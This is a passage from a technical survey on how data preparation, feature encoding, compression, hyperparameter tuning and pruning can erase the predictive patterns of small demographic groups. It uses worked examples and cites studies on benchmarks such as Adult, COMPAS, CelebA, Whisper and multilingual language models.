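These studies share a small set of old benchmarks. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers about 7,000 defendants, whose records may reflect policing as well as crime. German Credit has 1,000 people, the *Titanic* passenger list has 891 and Heart Disease has 297. Some of the tasks, such as predicting who survived the *Titanic*, involve no decision that could help or harm anyone. Another task is to predict who will buy a bank deposit, and being identified as a likely buyer is a doubtful benefit.

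Small datasets also make the results unstable, as Biswas and Rajan found for German Credit and *Titanic*. Their German Credit test sets contained 300 people, of whom only about 60 would be women with good credit. If a model identifies 85% of them, the standard error of that figure is nearly 5 percentage points. That is about as large as the biggest change that any filter made on the original data in Monjezi and colleagues' study.

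Results from one benchmark may not carry over to another. Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, tested eight common techniques, including selecting the highest-scoring features, with random forests on five datasets. As a group, the techniques improved fairness significantly on German Credit but not at all on Adult. Studies that use the same dataset may also compare different groups. On COMPAS, Parziale and colleagues compared men with women, while Biswas and Rajan, and Monjezi and colleagues, compared racial groups.

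The groups in these comparisons are usually large. Women, for instance, make up about a third of the Adult dataset. Selection is much more likely to keep a feature that matters to a third of the population than one that matters to a twentieth, so these experiments aren't a hard test of whether selection removes the patterns of small groups.

Most of the measures are also poor at detecting a lost pattern. The earlier rule that picks finance students has a selection-rate gap of zero, although it misclassifies 90% of the minority. The average of the gaps in true and false positive rates is also zero, because the minority's true positive rate is 80 points lower and its false positive rate 80 points higher. The rule would therefore be perfectly fair by two of Biswas and Rajan's four measures. It would also be perfectly fair by Elzayn and Goldin's total, because the two groups have the same share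 of bright students and unfairness in one direction can offset unfairness in the other. EOD reveals the problem here, but it doesn't count false positives.

Error rates for each group, which Khani and Liang reported in their photo experiment, would be more informative. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes a more systematic check, which removes one feature at a time and measures how unequally the errors of the model without it fall on the groups. It then shuffles the group labels many times, keeping the groups the same size, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, removing the feature hasn't eliminated the disparity.

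This check can still underestimate a feature that matters to only one group, because it starts from what the pooled model has learned. In the lasso example, the pooled model made little use of the minority's feature, so removing it would seem to harm the minority only modestly. To find out how much the feature could help, a builder has to add an interaction term or fit a separate model for the group, and compare the errors.

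## Experiments on encoding, grouping and compressing features

An interaction term or a separate model can recover a group's pattern only if the data still identify the group and record the feature in enough detail. Many routine transformations remove the group's identity or the needed detail, such as merging small categories, replacing categories with averages, compressing many features into a few, and filling in missing values with typical ones. The feature may still appear in the model after the pattern is lost.

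### Merging categories

Model builders often combine rare categories into one called "other". Suppose a lender has records of 60 opticians, 54 of whom repaid their loans, and 40 actors, 4 of whom did. The repayment rates are 90% and 10%, but the merged category has a rate of 58%. If the lender approves every category with a rate above 50%, it approves all 100 people and makes 42 mistakes, compared with 10 if it keeps the categories separate. If the cutoff is 60%, the lender rejects everyone, including the 54 opticians who would have repaid.

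The case for merging small categories is that their rates are unreliable. If a category's true rate is 30%, a rate estimated from 10 records has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A merged rate based on plenty of data is then the better estimate if it is within 14 points of the true rate. If the category has 100 records, the merged rate has to be within about 5 points. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019) describes merging as a common response to this problem. It also shows that the validation error can be a biased estimate of the error on new cases if the builder decides which categories are rare before setting aside the validation records.

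Like "other", broad official labels can hide differences. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, where patients could choose a specific label such as "Asian – Chinese" or a broad one such as "Asian". The models predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. Movva and colleagues measured performance in four ways for each outcome. In nine of the 12 resulting comparisons, performance varied more between the specific groups within a broad label than between the four broad labels. The admissions model, for instance, missed a larger share of the Brazilian patients who needed admission than of white patients as a whole.

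Group size explained little of this variation for the first two outcomes. For the same outcomes, letting every coefficient differ by specific group significantly improved the fit within all four broad labels. Even the severity rating that nurses assign on arrival had different implications for different groups. Giving each specific group its own intercept wouldn't capture this, because an intercept adds the same amount to every score in the group and leaves the ranking within it unchanged.

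The models in that study didn't use race, so it doesn't test whether training on specific labels would help. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky tested this in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) with census records from California. They labelled Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, two groups or more than ten, and trained six types of model each way. For every labelling, they measured the largest gap in true positive rates between the most specific groups.

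The most specific labels didn't always give the smallest gap. When the task was to predict who travels more than 20 minutes to work, a model that used only two labels had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Models may overfit when groups are small, and some groups may be similar enough to benefit from sharing data. Keeping people who gave their race as "other" in a separate group often worked best for predicting employment. For predicting income, two of the methods did better when each of these people joined the racial group of the most similar person in the data.

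Another experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain when merging is harmful. They trained each model on a single group, using the same number of people for each, then tested every model on Black women. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it.

| Model trained on | AUC for Black women, predicting income | AUC for Black women, predicting travel time |
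|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| White women | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Black men | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| White men | 0.76 | 0.59 |

For income, changing whose records the model was trained on made almost no difference, so pooling the records would disadvantage Black women little. For travel time, the model did clearly better for Black women when it was trained on their own records.

Wang and colleagues recommend measuring performance for the most specific groups available, whatever labels a builder uses for training. Published research seldom does this. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) found 59 studies that used the COMPAS dataset and explained how they handled race. Of these, 38 discarded some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six categories. In 53 of the studies, only two groups remained.

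Simson, Fabris and Kern also found that nine studies of the Bank Marketing dataset had prepared it in seven ways. Some divided customers by age, using different cutoffs, and others by job or marital status. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them. The rankings by F1 score were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the rankings by equalized odds had an average correlation of only 0.04. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since a model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single people alike. But a claim that one model is fairer than another on this dataset means little unless the researchers say how they prepared the data.

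### One-hot and target encoding

A builder who keeps every category can still lose the small ones at the next step, because a sparsity penalty can remove their one-hot columns. If a category makes up a share p of the records and its outcome rate differs from everyone else's by d, its standardised column has an association with the outcome of

sqrt(p × (1 − p)) × d

When the lasso considers a category's 0/1 column alone, it keeps the column only if the difference in outcome rate between that category and the other records, multiplied by the column's standard deviation, exceeds lambda. With a lambda of 0.05, a category with 30% of the records needs a difference of 11 percentage points, while one with 1% needs a difference of 50. When the lasso sets several of these coefficients to zero, it effectively merges those categories, even though the builder never chose to create an "other" category.

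Target encoding avoids the extra columns by replacing each category with its outcome rate in the training data. Because small categories have unreliable rates, builders usually smooth them towards the overall rate. Hernández (2026), in *When is simple target encoding optimal?*, gives the usual formula:

encoded value = (k + m × overall rate) / (n + m)

In this formula, n is the number of records in the category, k is the number of those with the outcome, and m sets the strength of the smoothing. If the overall rate is 20% and m is 20, a category in which 4 of 5 people have the outcome gets a value of (4 + 4) / 25, or 32%. A category with 400 of 500 gets 404 / 520, or about 78%. Both have an observed rate of 80%, but the formula gives that rate a weight of 96% in the large category and only 20% in the small one. The smoothing is sensible if the small category's high rate is a fluke, but otherwise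 it hides a real difference.

Target encoding can also remove the distinction between groups without smoothing. In the example of finance and mathematics students, half of each group is bright, so both groups get a value of 0.5. The encoded feature no longer separates them, so an interaction between it and mathematics can't recover the minority's pattern. One-hot encoding would preserve the distinction.

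Smoothing towards the overall rate makes most sense if rare categories have the same average outcome as common ones. Hernández tested a version of this assumption on 23 real features with many categories and rejected it for 21 of them. The outcome rate among categories that appeared exactly once in training is a better estimate for a category the model has never seen, because adding the new person's record to the training data would make their category one that appears exactly once.

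This matters for many predictions in sparse data. In the advertising and book datasets that Hernández studied, between 17% and 42% of predictions were for categories with no more than one training record. But correcting the assumption changed the average prediction error only slightly. Fixing m at 20, a common default, increased the error more when the best value for the data was very different. These averages don't show how the errors are distributed across groups of people, and identifiers for adverts and books are a poor substitute for demographic categories.

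In *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (2022), Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues tested encodings of ethnicity on the COMPAS dataset. Their models predicted whether the COMPAS software had rated a defendant as medium or high risk, not whether the person reoffended. Using ethnicity improved AUC but widened the gaps between groups. Target encoding without regularisation performed much like one-hot encoding.

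The researchers then tried smoothing and a second form of regularisation, which adds random noise to the encoded values during training so that the model relies on them less. Moderate noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, removed most of the gap in true positive rates and lowered overall AUC slightly. With the strongest regularisation, the results often matched those of a model that didn't use ethnicity. A builder can therefore remove almost all of a sensitive attribute's influence on a model while leaving it in the feature list.

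As the noise increased, AUC fell sharply for Asian and Native American defendants, two groups that each made up less than 1% of the data, but only slightly for African-American defendants, who made up 44%. Everyone in a group has the same encoded ethnicity, so in a logistic regression it can't directly change how the model ranks members of that group against each other. The drop in AUC must come from changes in the weights on other features, or from chance, since the two groups are so small.

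Mougan and colleagues also combined ethnicity and marital status into a single feature with 46 categories. They report that this worsened discrimination, because the largest gap in true positive rates was 16 points between the combined groups, compared with 1.5 points for ethnicity alone and 8 for marital status alone. But these figures come from models that didn't use either attribute, so the encoding can't have caused the increase. Larger differences can appear when people are divided into smaller groups, and the largest gap also tends to grow by chance as more groups are compared.

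### Compressing features

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many features with a few weighted combinations of them. It chooses the combinations that preserve as much of the data's overall variance as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average squared error when reconstructing the original features. A direction in which only a small group varies adds little to the overall variance, so PCA may discard it.

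For example, suppose two features have a mean of zero in both groups. The majority, 90% of the population, varies only in the first feature, with a variance of 1. The minority varies only in the second, with a variance of 4. Across the population, the first feature has a variance of 0.9 and the second 0.4. PCA with one dimension therefore keeps the first feature and discards the second, the only one that differs between minority members.

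Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found that PCA reconstructed women's faces less accurately than men's in a collection of photographs with 1,764 pixels each. When they kept 20 dimensions, the gap was up to about 10% of the total reconstruction error. The gap remained when they sampled men and women equally, so the greater number of men in the collection wasn't the only cause.

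Their remedy, Fair PCA, first calculates how accurately each group's data could be reconstructed if compressed separately. It then looks for a shared compression that minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, where a group's loss is its extra reconstruction error compared with separate compression. If one group's data is hard to compress in any way, minimising the larger total error instead could reduce accuracy for the other group without helping the first.

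In the two-feature example, each group could be reconstructed perfectly by itself, so its loss is simply its error.

| Method | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA, one dimension | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Fair PCA, one dimension | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Either method, two dimensions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equalising the losses doubles the average error, but adding a dimension removes the conflict. Samadi and colleagues proved more generally that an efficient algorithm can match the worst-group loss of the best fair compression by using at most one extra dimension for two groups, or k − 1 for k groups. On the face data, Fair PCA reduced the loss for women and increased it for men.

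*Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) adds components in sequence. On COMPAS, each step increased the loss equally for both groups until the method reached eight dimensions, so a model builder could stop earlier without favouring either group. The method ran in under three seconds on every dataset, while one using the 2018 approach was slow on the larger datasets.

These experiments measure how well the compressed data reproduce the original features, not how well a model predicts outcomes from the compressed data. Losing the background of a photograph might not matter, but losing a low-variance feature that predicts illness in one group could matter a great deal. PCA doesn't use the outcome, so neither the ordinary nor the fair version accounts for this difference. Biswas and Rajan's credit pipeline made predictions from compressed features, but it also selected features, so its results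 don't isolate the effect of compression.

### Filling in missing values

Most models need a value for every feature, so builders often replace missing values with an average. This can weaken a subgroup's pattern even when the average is correct. In the lasso example, the minority's feature had a pooled association of 0.2 with the outcome. If half of the minority's values were missing at random and the builder replaced them with the mean of zero, the association would fall to 0.1, because the filled-in records contribute nothing to it.

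The builder also has to decide whether to fill in a group's missing values with the group's own average or the population's. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, proved that the group's average can be worse. Filling in the same number for every missing value gives an average squared error equal to the variance of the missing values plus the squared distance between that number and their true mean. The better choice is therefore whichever average is closer to that mean, which the builder can't calculate because the values weren't recorded.

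Suppose the recorded weights in a hospital average 80 kg. In one group, doctors weigh only patients who look underweight, so the group's recorded weights average 55 kg while its unrecorded weights average 75 kg. Filling in the missing weights with the group's recorded average would make them 20 kg too low on average, while using the hospital's recorded average would make them only 5 kg too high. If the group's weights were missing at random, perhaps because its members live far from a clinic, the group's average would be the better choice.

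Jeanselme and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations and on MIMIC III, a widely used set of hospital records. Neither approach consistently reduced the differences between groups. In some cases, two methods with similar overall accuracy produced gaps in opposite directions, which a model builder who checked only overall accuracy would miss. The team recommends testing several methods and reporting each group's results, but few researchers seem to do this. In a review the team cites, only 24% of papers on clinical machine learning examined how their handling of missing data affected the conclusions.

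Results from other studies of imputation are mixed. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes one that found imputation more accurate but less fair than deleting incomplete records, measuring fairness only by the selection-rate gap. Jeanselme and colleagues cite two others that found mean imputation fairer than deletion. Zhang and Long (2021) compared seven imputation methods and found "severe" unfairness with all of them, which tended to increase with the share of missing values, though the 2025 review notes that they never defined "severe".

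### Rare words and scripts

Text models have a similar problem with rare words. If a group writes 1% of the documents and uses a word in half of them, and no one else uses it, the word appears in 0.5% of all documents. A builder who keeps only words that appear in at least 1% of documents will leave it out of the model. There is little direct evidence of how much such cutoffs affect predictions for small groups.

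Large language models usually split rare words instead of dropping them. Their tokenizers, which divide text into the units a model processes, often use byte-pair encoding. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that this method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new unit. English dominates most training text, so English words tend to become single units while words in less common languages remain split into several.

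*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) compared three tokenizers on 120 items of text. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and about 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5's and Mistral's. Script wasn't the only cause, since Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, had the highest ratio with GPT-4o's tokenizer. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found that choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language significantly reduced such differences, while training tokenizers on the same content in every language did not.

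Longer sequences take more computation to process and leave less room for other text. But splitting a word preserves information that dropping it would destroy, because the model can learn to combine the pieces if it sees enough examples. The ratios therefore measure a difference in computation, not how much less accurate a model's predictions are for speakers of Bengali or Yoruba.

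## Experiments on hyperparameter tuning and pruning

Two developers who use the same records and features can still produce models that treat groups very differently if they choose different hyperparameters. Several research teams have held the data fixed and varied only these settings. Others have pruned neural networks, removing many weights but no input features, and measured which groups lost accuracy.

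### Equally accurate models with different gaps

In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021) tried random combinations of hyperparameter settings on the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets. They used linear models, neural networks, random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. On COMPAS, one random forest was 69% accurate with an unfairness score of 0.13, while another was 67% accurate with a score of 0.04.

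They then trained 1,000 models for each combination of algorithm and dataset, and estimated how much each setting contributed to the variation in the selection-rate gap. The most influential settings were generally those that control regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. These were the maximum tree depth for random forests and the penalty strength for linear models.

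Perrone and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model in which the sensitive attribute is unrelated to the other features. Changing a person's group then changes their score by the weight on that attribute. If the weight is 0.5, and 12% of a group score less than 0.5 below the cutoff, the selection-rate gap can't exceed 12 points. A stronger penalty shrinks the weight, so group membership changes fewer decisions. If the penalty keeps growing, every weight approaches zero and everyone gets the same prediction, which satisfies every fairness definition in their paper.

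A model can therefore have a small gap even if it has lost minority patterns, as in the lasso example. Suppose a lender has 900 majority applicants, 80% of whom would repay, and 100 minority applicants, 50% of whom would repay. The table compares three penalties using invented figures. Each pair lists the majority first, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Penalty | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers approved | Wrong | Overall error | Selection-rate gap | EOD |
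|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% / 80% | 30% / 20% | 14% / 20% | 14.6% | 28 | 10 |
| Moderate | 95% / 90% | 30% / 70% | 10% / 40% | 13.0% | 2 | 5 |
| Very strong (approves everyone) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 20% / 50% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

Raising the penalty from weak to moderate improves overall error, the selection-rate gap and the EOD, but doubles the minority's error. The model has lost the information that separated good minority borrowers from bad ones, so it now approves most of both. In one experiment, Perrone and colleagues limited the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates to 5 points each. The model with the moderate penalty would fail that test because its false positive rates differ by 40 points, but the model that approves everyone would pass.

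When Perrone and colleagues limited the gap in selection rates between groups to 5 points on the Adult dataset, random search found only a model with an error of about 23.7%, the same as predicting a low income for everyone. An existing fairness method called adversarial debiasing had the same error under a looser limit of 10 points. Their own search method, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones, reduced the error to 17.5% under the looser limit. Tuning can therefore narrow the gap without making the model useless, but you can't tell from the gap alone whether the model is still useful.

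### Settings for decision trees

Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*, searched the settings of five types of model on six prediction tasks. Among logistic regressions within one percentage point of the best accuracy on Adult, the EOD between men and women ranged from 0.1 to 23.0 percentage points. For random forests, the range was 7.5 to 23.0. The gaps on COMPAS varied much less, but those models predicted reoffending with up to 97% accuracy, compared with about 69% for Perrone and colleagues' models, probably because one of the features revealed the outcome.

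The team fitted small decision trees to the results to find out which settings separated the fairer models from the others. For random forests, *max_features* appeared in 170 of 180 explanatory trees and *min_weight_fraction_leaf* in 160.

The *max_features* setting limits how many features the algorithm may consider at each split. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues connect it to Zhang and Harman's finding that models with fewer features are less fair. The setting may well matter, but this explanation is doubtful. The comparison is loose, because each split draws a new random set of candidate features and the forest as a whole can still use every feature. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also describe scikit-learn's "auto" option as unrestricted, but for classifiers in the version they used, it meant the square root of the number of features, the same as the restricted option "sqrt".

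Their account of *min_weight_fraction_leaf* is more convincing. This parameter sets the minimum leaf size as a share of the training data, so it can stop a tree from isolating a small group, as in the earlier examples. Because the minimum grows with the dataset, collecting more records doesn't help.

Large leaves are also a form of regularisation, so this seems to conflict with Perrone and colleagues' result, but the lending example shows how both can be true. As the penalty increases, the gap in false positive rates first rises from 10 points to 40, because the model loses the minority's pattern, and then falls to zero, because it loses everyone else's too.

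Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also used their tool to pick the least biased settings. For random forests on German Credit, this cut the EOD from 11.6 points to 0.1 and raised accuracy from 74.0% to 78.1%. But they picked the smallest of many EODs and reported it on the same 250 people, so the low value is partly luck. For two other types of model on that dataset, the chosen settings gave an EOD of zero and an accuracy of 70.4% in every run. That accuracy roughly matches the dataset's share of good credit risks, so these models probably approved everyone. The search also kept each dataset fixed. When Monjezi and colleagues varied the data, they found no setting that was always fair.

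### Adding fairness to an automated search

Automated model-building software can choose the records, features, model type and settings together. Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, compared a search that considered only predictive performance with one that gave fairness a weight of 20%. On average across three datasets, the search that included fairness improved the fairness measures by 14.5%, lowered predictive performance by 9.4%, and used 35.7% less data. It also chose simpler models more often, such as logistic regression instead of large ensembles.

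A search could make a model look fair by giving everyone the negative prediction, so Simões and Correia included the true positive rate in the performance score. On a credit-card dataset, that rate still fell from 37% to 26% as the selection-rate gap narrowed from 49 points to 34, so some of the apparent gain may have come from finding fewer of the people who would default. On Adult, the equalized odds difference fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. They measured it across every combination of age, race and sex, which includes some very small groups.

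### Average accuracy as a guide to the worst group

Developers might not need a fairness criterion if the settings that are best on average are also best for the worst-served group. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 model types on eight datasets. They divided each dataset into four groups by two traits, usually including race or sex. Overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-served group had a median correlation of 0.87, so tuning for one usually gave good results on the other.

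That correlation covers poor settings as well as good ones, so it is less informative about the choice between models that are almost equally accurate. The groups are also fairly large, because people are divided by only two binary traits, so each group's errors noticeably affect the average. The worst-served group isn't always the disadvantaged one. About 30% of men in Adult have high incomes, compared with 11% of women, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is much less accurate for men.

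Gardner and colleagues found that ensembles of decision trees matched or beat methods designed to protect groups, and that their worst-group accuracy varied less with hyperparameter settings. The tree ensembles also took far less time to tune. On the largest dataset, about 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on an ordinary processor, while 3,250 runs of one robust neural-network method took 58 days on a graphics processor.

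The criterion for choosing a model mattered more for those robust networks. Some researchers select them by conditional value at risk, which averages the loss over the worst-predicted fraction of individuals and needs no group labels. On several datasets, robust networks chosen this way had significantly lower worst-group accuracy than those chosen by overall accuracy. The individuals with the highest losses may be spread across all groups, so reducing their losses doesn't necessarily help any particular group.

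### Regularisation in neural networks

Strong regularisation can also improve predictions for a small group, if the training method gives that group enough weight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with group-robust training, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Group-robust training requires group labels for the training data but not for new cases.

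One of their datasets, Waterbirds, places photos of birds on new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the network predicts whether a celebrity is blond, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 images. The table gives accuracy on new images for the group with the lowest accuracy.

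| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the networks are large enough to classify almost every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups. No group has a high training loss, so group-robust training has little to correct. Accuracy on the rare groups is low only for new images, because the networks have memorised the few training examples from these groups without learning a rule that generalises.

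A strong penalty prevents the network from memorising every training image, so it has to get some wrong. Under ordinary training, misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 points, and the network misclassifies most of them. Its training accuracy for the worst group falls to 35.7%. Group-robust training gives errors on that group more weight, which keeps the figure at 97.5%, and the penalty helps the network generalise to new images.

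The ordinary networks lose accuracy on the small group for the same reason the lasso does, but their penalty shrinks weights without setting them to zero, so the problem isn't limited to methods that drop features. Not every form of regularisation helps. In group-robust training on a language task, early stopping raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, but a stronger penalty didn't improve it.

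### Pruned image models

Pruning makes a network smaller and reduces the compute needed to run it. The most common method deletes the weights closest to zero, and the share deleted is called the sparsity. A pruned network still receives every input feature but has less capacity to represent patterns in them.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned networks that predicted blond hair in CelebA. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity to separate the effect of pruning from chance. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 94.07% at 90% sparsity, and to 93.39% at 95%. The next table shows the effect by group. The figures after pruning are calculated from the relative changes reported in the paper.

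| Group | Error, unpruned → 95% sparsity | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Younger people | 5.2% → 6.2% | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% |
| Older people | 5.7% → 7.8% | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that the false positive rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, and link this to the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training set. In absolute terms, the rate rose by about half a percentage point for men and a quarter of a point for women. The explanation is incomplete, because the false positives among men are dark-haired men labelled as blond, who belong to a group that isn't rare. The false negative rate, which does concern blond people, rose more for women. The comparison by age is clearer, with error rising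 by about two percentage points for older people and one for younger people.

The network missed 63% of blond men before pruning, and pruning raised that share somewhat. A builder who compared the two networks only by overall accuracy would not have noticed the high miss rate or its increase.

### Why pruning affects groups differently

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much pruning can increase a group's loss. If pruning moves the weights by a distance d, then

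increase in the group's loss ≤ (gradient × d) + (½ × curvature × d²) + smaller terms

The gradient is the slope of the group's loss as the weights begin to move, and the curvature is how quickly that slope changes.

Small groups tend to have larger gradients. Training stops where the average loss is flat, so the groups' gradients, weighted by size, cancel out. If the majority is 90% of the data and the minority 10%, the minority's gradient must be nine times as large. For example, if the gradients are 0.1 and 0.9, multiplying each by a distance of 0.2 gives a first term of 0.02 for the majority and 0.18 for the minority.

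Curvature tends to be larger for groups whose members are close to the decision boundary. Each person's contribution to the curvature depends partly on q × (1 − q), where q is their predicted probability of having the outcome. This product is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.01 when q is 0.99. Pruning is more likely to reverse an uncertain prediction than a confident one.

Tran and colleagues pruned a network that classified ethnicity in UTKFace, a collection of face photos. White people made up 42% of the data, and the network's accuracy for them held steady or rose with heavy pruning. Its accuracy fell sharply for people labelled "Others", who made up 7%.

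The formula gives only an upper limit, and pruning doesn't necessarily hurt the minority. With two groups, the gradients point in opposite directions, so a small change in the weights that raises one group's loss lowers the other's. In another test, Tran and colleagues compared age groups and found that the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 17.9 points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 at 90%. Their remedy, which retrains the pruned network to equalise the groups' losses, cut the gap at 90% sparsity to 5.0 points but lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%.

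*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that moderate pruning does not necessarily increase bias, but that disparities for particular traits appeared at high sparsity.

### Speech and language models

Recent tests on speech and language models show the same mix of harm and inconsistency. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed whole layers from Whisper, a speech-recognition network, after connecting it to a language model that writes the transcript. They retrained the connection at each step so that every version was usable. The table gives the largest Whisper model's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

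| Speakers | Unpruned | 2 of 32 layers removed | 8 of 32 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7 | 13.1 | 26.5 |
| White | 20.6 | 20.1 | 31.7 |
| Native American | 21.5 | 19.0 | 33.5 |
| Black | 27.2 | 28.1 | 51.0 |
| Everyone | 21.6 | 21.1 | 37.6 |

Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers, who already had the highest rate. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have adopted the smaller model. The increase for Black speakers was statistically significant, but Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once and resampled recordings rather than speakers, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

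By eight layers, the gap in error rate between Black and Asian speakers had widened from 13.5 points to 24.5. The ratio between the two rates hardly changed, from 1.99 to 1.92, because both roughly doubled. Whether the disparity grew therefore depends on the measure, although a transcript with half its words wrong is useless, while one with a quarter wrong may not be. On a different collection of recordings, accent gaps persisted after pruning but didn't clearly widen.

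Pruning can hurt a model's performance much more in languages with less training data than in English. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and asked it questions in several languages. The model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. *M-Wanda* (2025) found that Llama models became substantially worse at predicting text when sparsity rose from 45% to 50%, especially in underrepresented languages. It questioned the common practice of pruning to 50% by default.

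Rare facts don't follow this pattern as closely. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested three language models with 11 compression methods, including pruning and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits. Mild compression preserved common and rare facts at similar rates, while stronger compression removed a larger share of the common facts the models knew than of the rare ones. Before compression, though, accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on common facts. For example, if accuracy falls from 50% to 25% on common facts and from 15% to 10% on rare ones, the model has lost half of the common facts it knew and a third of the rare ones, but it still knows far more of the common ones.

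Many other studies test compressed models for stereotypes rather than for poor predictions about particular groups. A typical question describes two people and asks which is more likely to fail a driving test. The description gives no evidence either way, so the correct answer is "not stated". In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the weights from several models and found that whether scores rose or fell depended on the pruning method. Llama-3.1-8B answered 30.1% of one set of questions correctly before pruning. Deleting the smallest weights lowered this to 17.9%, while Wanda, a method that also considers how strongly each weight's input is activated, raised it to 42.0%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, both methods lowered the score.

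Averages hide changes in these tests too. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study of 50 quantised models in which overall bias scores changed by less than 2%, while differences between demographic groups reached 18.6%. By contrast, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found slight increases in stereotyping that were generally consistent across groups.

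### Tuning on the error of each group

Kolluri and colleagues recommend making the worst-served group's error an explicit criterion when choosing a pruned model, and the same approach works for any hyperparameter. The approach requires group labels on the validation data and becomes unreliable when groups are small.

Suppose a builder tries 100 settings, and every resulting model has a true accuracy of 80% for a group with 50 validation records. The standard error of each estimate is 5.7 points. If the estimates were independent, the best of the 100 would appear to be about 94% accurate. With 1,000 records, it would appear to be about 83% accurate. Models tested on the same people make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller. The builder still needs fresh records to measure the accuracy of the chosen model.

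Chance also affects which group appears worst. If ten groups of 50 all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest estimate will typically be about 71%. A builder who tunes for that group may be responding to noise. Kolluri and colleagues analyse a group only if it has at least 200 recordings and 30 minutes of audio, which makes the estimates steadier but leaves the smallest groups unchecked.

Comparing two models on the same people removes some of the noise. In the earlier cross-validation example, a weaker penalty cut a subgroup's error rate from 30% to 20%. The subgroup makes up 5% of the data, so 1,000 records include 50 of its members, and the model makes 10 mistakes on them instead of 15. Suppose the weaker penalty corrects seven mistakes and introduces two. If the models were equally good on the subgroup, a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time. At the same rates, the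 builder would need about 130 subgroup members for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

A builder who waits for statistical significance would therefore keep the strong penalty, even though the weaker one is much better for the subgroup. The builder can instead consider every setting whose overall error is within, say, one point of the lowest, and choose the one whose worst group has the lowest error. The weaker penalty raises overall error by only 0.45 points, so it would be among those settings and would probably be chosen.

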